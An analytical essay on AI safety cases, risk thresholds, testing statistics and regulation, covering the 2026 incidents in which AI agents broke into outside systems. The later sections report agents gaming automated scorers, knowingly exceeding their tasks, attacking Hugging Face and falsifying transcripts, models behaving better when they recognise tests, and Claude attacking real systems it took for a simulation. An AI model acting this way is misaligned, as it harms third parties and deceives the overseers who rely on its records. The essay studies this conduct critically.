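The example is less convincing on deceptive alignment. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developers didn't intend) from over 10% to under 1%. An obvious defeater is that the model may have learned to recognise the tests. The developer can record this defeater in the York diagram, but the diagram doesn't resolve it.

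### How far the critique succeeds

Defenders of the early AI cases can reply that these were only sketches. Buhl and colleagues say they don't claim their example would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems. They add that some industries begin a safety case before building the system, and that safety cases could help developers decide whether to start training a model. It would be unfair to criticise such a sketch for being incomplete. The York diagram is also a sketch, which its authors plan to develop further.

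This reply works for the 2024 papers, but less well for what came later. Researchers at the AI Security Institute built their templates on Clymer's framework, and companies cited safety cases in their policies. Brevity no longer accounts for the gap if people keep building on a sketch that covers only release.

A second reply is that a new method can be justified on its own merits. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing out an argument exposes weak assumptions, and that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because it treats the system as unsafe until somebody shows otherwise. These reasons don't depend on nuclear power or aviation, so they are good reasons even if AI safety cases have little in common with the older ones. The appeal to other industries was also never very strong evidence, because there is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents there.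 The York proposal has the same weakness, since it relies on the same record.

The comparison to aircraft is also imperfect because engineers can predict much more about a wing from its design than about a model from the design of its training, as Khlaaf pointed out. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that very high confidence in a system requires a thorough understanding of how it works inside, and that this is currently infeasible for machine learning. Evidence about training can therefore show that a developer was careful, but it reveals less about the finished model than design evidence reveals about an aircraft. This is partly why some developers rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

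The York researchers seem right that a safety case should cover the whole life of a model. Most of what they ask for is practical, and developers already have much of the information. But a developer that did all of it would still not know whether a very capable model was deceiving its testers.

### Whether companies will write good safety cases

Greenblatt has a more basic doubt about whether companies will produce convincing cases at all when the danger is greatest. In his article on high-assurance cases, he considers AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. A high-assurance case might have to show that a company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime is below 0.25%. If companies build such AI within four years, Greenblatt thinks they have less than a 20% chance of producing such a case.

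One reason is security, because the company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable governments. Another is scheming. Greenblatt gives about a 15% chance to an optimistic scenario in which all the evidence points away from scheming. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at around 3%, so the company would need some other argument that reduced the risk about twelvefold.

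AI could speed up the safety research. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate is that earlier AI systems would add the equivalent of six years of work. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases themselves.

These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and somebody who thinks scheming is unlikely will reach different ones. His prediction of how companies will behave depends less on them. He expects companies that cannot make a safety case to carry on anyway, because a long pause would leave them unable to compete. He even thinks a relatively responsible company often should carry on, to help reduce the risks from its competitors. An offshore oil operator can't carry on without a safety case if the regulator can keep its platform closed.

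In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt adds that writing a safety case could make researchers' judgement worse, because they would have to argue that a model is safe while under pressure to make their employer look good. He would prefer a report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Independent reviewers would comment on the report. After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave similarly recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea.

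The York reply is that Greenblatt is describing bad safety cases. A good one collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what he wants from a report. This is a fair account of what the method requires, but it does not answer his point about incentives, since BAE Systems also had a method to follow and an independent adviser to check its work.

Greenblatt himself raises a better argument for safety cases. When evidence is scarce, neither safety nor danger can be proved, so a company would seem to have reason to stop if it bears the burden of proof, and permission to continue if its critics do. He agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but expects them to produce poor safety cases rather than pause. As a compromise, he proposes that developers attempt a safety case inside the risk report, where reviewers can criticise it. This would be close to the York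 approach, with the reviewers supplying the defeaters, but it doesn't settle who can stop a company whose case fails.

### Who sets the target

A safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough". In the insulin pump example, that definition came from outside guidance. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of using safety cases to set the safety target themselves. They quote an edition of Google DeepMind's framework that refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". In their view this is backwards, because a safety case should show that a system meets a target derived from a risk threshold set beforehand. A company that chooses the target while writing the case can choose one that its system already meets.

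DeepMind's wording can be read more charitably. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may help with a serious crime no more than once in ten years, on average, and the developer expects 1,000 attempts a year. The safeguards can then let through no more than one attempt in 10,000. A developer could reasonably work out that figure in a safety case, and Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that a case must show that its targets are well founded. But the calculation depends on the regulator's limit, and they argue that no democratic process has set such a limit for frontier AI and that companies are therefore choosing it for everybody else.

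## Standards, acceptable risk and the limits of testing

Engineers can do little with a limit such as one serious crime in ten years until somebody turns it into a target for a particular safeguard. In older industries, safety standards explain how to do this. A standard is an agreed document that sets out what developers must do and what evidence assessors should ask for, so that companies don't each invent their own rules.

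### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in the late 1990s, is a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. Several industries have adapted it, and ISO 26262 is the version for road vehicles. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 identify the hazards, decide how much each safeguard must reduce the risk, and assign the safeguard a safety integrity level (SIL), a graded limit on how often it may fail when needed.

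| Level | How often the safeguard may fail when it has to act |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% of the time |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Suppose a tank at a chemical plant starts to overfill 50 times a year, and an automatic valve is meant to shut off the flow. The plant can tolerate one spill every ten years, or 0.1 spills a year. The valve therefore has to cut spills by a factor of 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500. It can fail at most once in 500 attempts, or 0.2% of the time, which is in the band for SIL 2.

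The table applies only to safeguards that have to act no more than once a year. For those that must act more often, IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour, so a real valve with this workload would get its level from a different table. The table's simpler scale is still better for thinking about a filter on an AI model, because a filter can let one request through and go on blocking others.

The level also affects how engineers develop software. IEC 61508 lists techniques for specifying, writing and checking programs, and recommends them more strongly at higher levels. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

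### How many tests are enough

Suppose a developer wants to show that a filter misses no more than 0.2% of dangerous requests. If the true rate were 0.2%, the filter would have a 99.8% chance of passing any one test, but only about a 5% chance of passing 1,500 in a row (0.998^1,500 ≈ 0.05). After 1,500 tests without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.2%. In general, the number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate, provided the filter passes them all. If it fails once, the developer needs about 2,400 tests in total to support the same claim.

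Demonstrating a limit of 0.001%, the strict end of SIL 4, takes about 300,000 tests. If a person spent ten minutes on each result, judging them all would take 50,000 hours.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. Both assumptions are harder to meet with AI. If a developer tests a filter on 1,500 rewordings of the same request, it may succeed or fail on nearly all of them for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than 1,500 independent tests. Uses also change, so a filter that developers tested on conversations may receive quite different requests once customers connect the model to their email.

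Attackers make failure rates measured in tests an even less reliable guide to failures in use, because they choose the inputs. People who want a forbidden answer from an AI model try one wording after another and can share any that works, whereas people don't normally adjust the conditions in a chemical tank to find ones that make the valve stick. A filter that failed 0.1% of the time in tests might then fail against most of the attacks it meets the following week.

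The model may also be able to tell a test from real use. OpenAI reported signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra in its November 2026 system card. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, another 100,000 tests of the same kind will make the result look more precise without making it more representative of real use.

The calculation is still useful for catching overconfidence. Even if every assumption holds, 200 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%.

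### Standards for machine learning

Standards bodies have started to cover machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can handle class I with existing safety standards. Those standards fall short for class II, but engineers can identify other properties and methods that fill the gap. For class III, engineers can't identify properties and methods that would fill it. A large language model that performed a safety function would probably belong in class III, because there is no agreement yet on what evidence would be enough. The report gives only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

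ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, from 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without a human supervisor. Philip Koopman, the keynote speaker at the first WAISE workshop, led its drafting. UL 4600 requires developers to produce a safety case and provides long lists of topics to address, but it doesn't prescribe a design.

None of these documents covers frontier AI as such, because they all assume a product with a fairly definite job. A carmaker could apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a pedestrian detector, but OpenAI couldn't use it to decide whether to release a model. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations manage AI, does apply to frontier developers, and Anthropic has a certificate under it. However, the auditor checks that the company has a process for assessing risk, not that any model's risk is below a particular level.

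AI developers have offered to help set safety standards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police themselves under government supervision. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic similarly argue that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could prevent a "race to the bottom".

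Writing a workable standard will require help from AI companies, because they know the most about their models. But a testing body needs a pass mark, and the companies that have to pass would benefit from a low one.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Chauncey Starr, an engineer and pioneer of risk analysis who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, divided the work of managing risk between engineers and society. Engineers estimate how likely and how severe the harms are. Society then decides, through its representatives and regulators, how much risk to accept, which sets the risk threshold above which somebody must act. Starr considered a society autocratic if technical experts also made that decision. Khlaaf and Myers West, who object to AI companies choosing their own safety targets, rely on this division.

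Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. This is a limit on individual risk, the chance that a given person dies in a year. Societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people at once. Khlaaf and Myers West, again following Starr, associate a heavy emphasis on societal risk with autocracies and armed forces, and write that democracies use both measures.

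A limit on individual risk isn't enough when the feared harm is human extinction. A technology with a one in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone would just meet Starr's limit, because each person's annual risk would be 100 in a million. Over a century, though, the chance of extinction would be about 1%. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a much stricter limit on societal risk, and can have democratic reasons for wanting one.

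Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold, which some people have proposed for AI that does human work. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The clinic in the earlier example could still reasonably ask whether its classifier misses more melanomas than its clinicians do. But that comparison isn't enough, because the classifier might match the clinicians' total while missing nearly every melanoma in one group of patients.

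### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British regulators combine fixed limits with a judgement about cost. The Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, however useful the activity is. It considers a risk below about one in a million broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

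A railway might have to spend £1 million on a barrier that will probably save one life, but it wouldn't have to spend £1 billion. Operators can compare the cost of a barrier with the lives it would save because they have records of past accidents, and they can also look at what well-run companies already do.

The comparison is much harder for extinction. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million. At that price, 8 billion lives are worth £16 quadrillion, so it would be worth spending £16 billion to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million, even without counting future generations. Somebody who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction could use ALARP to demand almost any precaution, including a halt, while somebody who thinks the chance is zero could use it to demand none. ALARP provides no way to choose between those estimates, and frontier AI has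 little settled good practice to use instead.

### Estimating the risk

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to make such estimates more disciplined in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate, for instance, how likely a reactor core is to be damaged. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to the damage and combine the failure rates of the pumps, valves and power supplies involved.

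Wisakanto and colleagues give several reasons why this doesn't transfer directly. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Developers may change its behaviour by training it further after the assessment. An AI system can also fail in a way that wasn't in anybody's diagram.

In their version, assessors start with what the model can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each of these could lead to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as a tenfold range, because they don't have the data for exact probabilities, and they record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card, which decision-makers compare with the level of risk they have decided to accept.

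The written assumptions are probably the most useful part of a risk estimate. If an estimate depends on how many criminals will try to misuse a model, a police analyst who knows nothing about neural networks can correct that number. But uncertainty multiplies across steps. If a path to disaster has three steps and the estimate for each spans a factor of ten, the combined estimate spans a factor of a thousand, and the true risk could easily be on either side of a threshold.

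### Missing thresholds

Britain doesn't yet have a threshold to compare with. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others concern independent verification of safety claims, controls on how companies train and use models internally, and a power to stop deployment. The MPs' position is close to Starr's. They want the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers and industry.

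The government has done little of this so far. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but has not introduced such a law. The government has taken new powers to make regulations on AI safety, intended mainly for illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them by mid-October 2026. A British threshold would also have limited reach, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The committee is therefore gathering evidence on a possible global convention.

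In the United States, Anthropic has drafted a bill that sets a threshold for blocking AI models, and has been showing it to federal lawmakers. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's account of the bill and calls the bill "a bad joke". Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

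Congress would still have to pass the bill, so Anthropic isn't deciding for everybody quite as Khlaaf and Myers West describe. The bigger problem is that the figures cover only severity. "Foreseeable" and "imminent" could describe a 1% chance or a 60% chance. Safety engineers also ask how often such a disaster may happen, and the bill as Politico describes it sets no limit.

### The break-ins of 2026

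In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. People disagreed about whether this was mainly a failure of security or of alignment.

Khlaaf blamed poor security in remarks to Bloomberg in September, which the AI Now Institute lists. She said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the OpenAI agents well short of Hugging Face's data. Poor security explains how the agents could get out. If OpenAI's isolation had worked, it would have protected Hugging Face regardless of the agents' goals.

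The main source on why the agents attacked Hugging Face is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had been given tasks that were mistakenly impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also risked failing their own task to get information for the group.

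METR's investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This matters for the security reading too, because transcripts are one way staff find out what agents are doing. However, the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says that no important redactions went unmarked. METR was assigned to study the agents' behaviour, so its emphasis on behaviour is not evidence against Khlaaf's view of the security.

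In all four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. The models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

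Either remedy might have been enough in these cases. A correct configuration would have kept Claude off the internet, and a more careful model would have stopped when the evidence suggested it was attacking somebody's real computers. The cases also reverse the usual worry about testing, because the models mistook real systems for part of a test and behaved badly.

A separate case is harder to blame on faulty isolation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A security engineer could argue for less access, but many useful agents need the internet, so at some point their developers have to rely on how the agents behave.

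In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and they think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they regard AI control, the work of restraining agents whatever their goals, as an unsolved problem that will get harder as agents improve. They would spend additional money on control before alignment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

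Their view fits the evidence better than either simpler view. The Hugging Face attack shows that a leading developer neglected protections that already existed, which supports Khlaaf's case for ordinary engineering discipline. But the attack can't show that the same protections would hold against a much more capable agent.

### Extinction claims and ordinary safeguards

In a *Nature* article on 22 September 2026, "Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate", Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as high-risk industries such as aviation and banking do. In a separate *Nature* feature that day, she called claims that AI could wipe out humanity "fear-mongering" and said she was much more worried about unreliable AI in settings where mistakes can kill people. She had told CNN a few days earlier that scientific claims must be falsifiable,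 meaning that evidence could in principle prove them wrong.

It is fair to ask for a specific account of how AI would cause extinction, because safety analysts can do little with a general fear. But forecasts of rare disasters are hard to falsify. Nuclear engineers estimated the chance of severe reactor accidents before many had happened, because they could check the intermediate steps, such as how often a pump fails. Researchers can also check some of the steps in an argument about extinction. METR, for example, found agents knowingly going beyond their instructions and tampering with records of what they did. These findings fall far short of showing that AI will kill everybody, but they do show that parts of the argument can be tested against evidence.

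Some people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously want much the same safeguards as Khlaaf. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, warned in *The Atlantic* that AI agents could soon escape human control and conceivably wipe out humanity. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he wants leading AI companies to operate like the aviation or nuclear power industries, with careful planning and layers of redundant safeguards, so that an "occasional and inevitable human error" doesn't lead to disaster.

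Khlaaf and Robinson could therefore support many of the same rules, including strict isolation during tests. They would probably disagree about how much risk to accept and when to stop. A regulator can let developers learn from accidents, as aviation has done, if the worst outcome is a hacked company or a wrong diagnosis. But if the worst outcome is extinction, the safeguards have to work the first time, even against an agent looking for a way through them.
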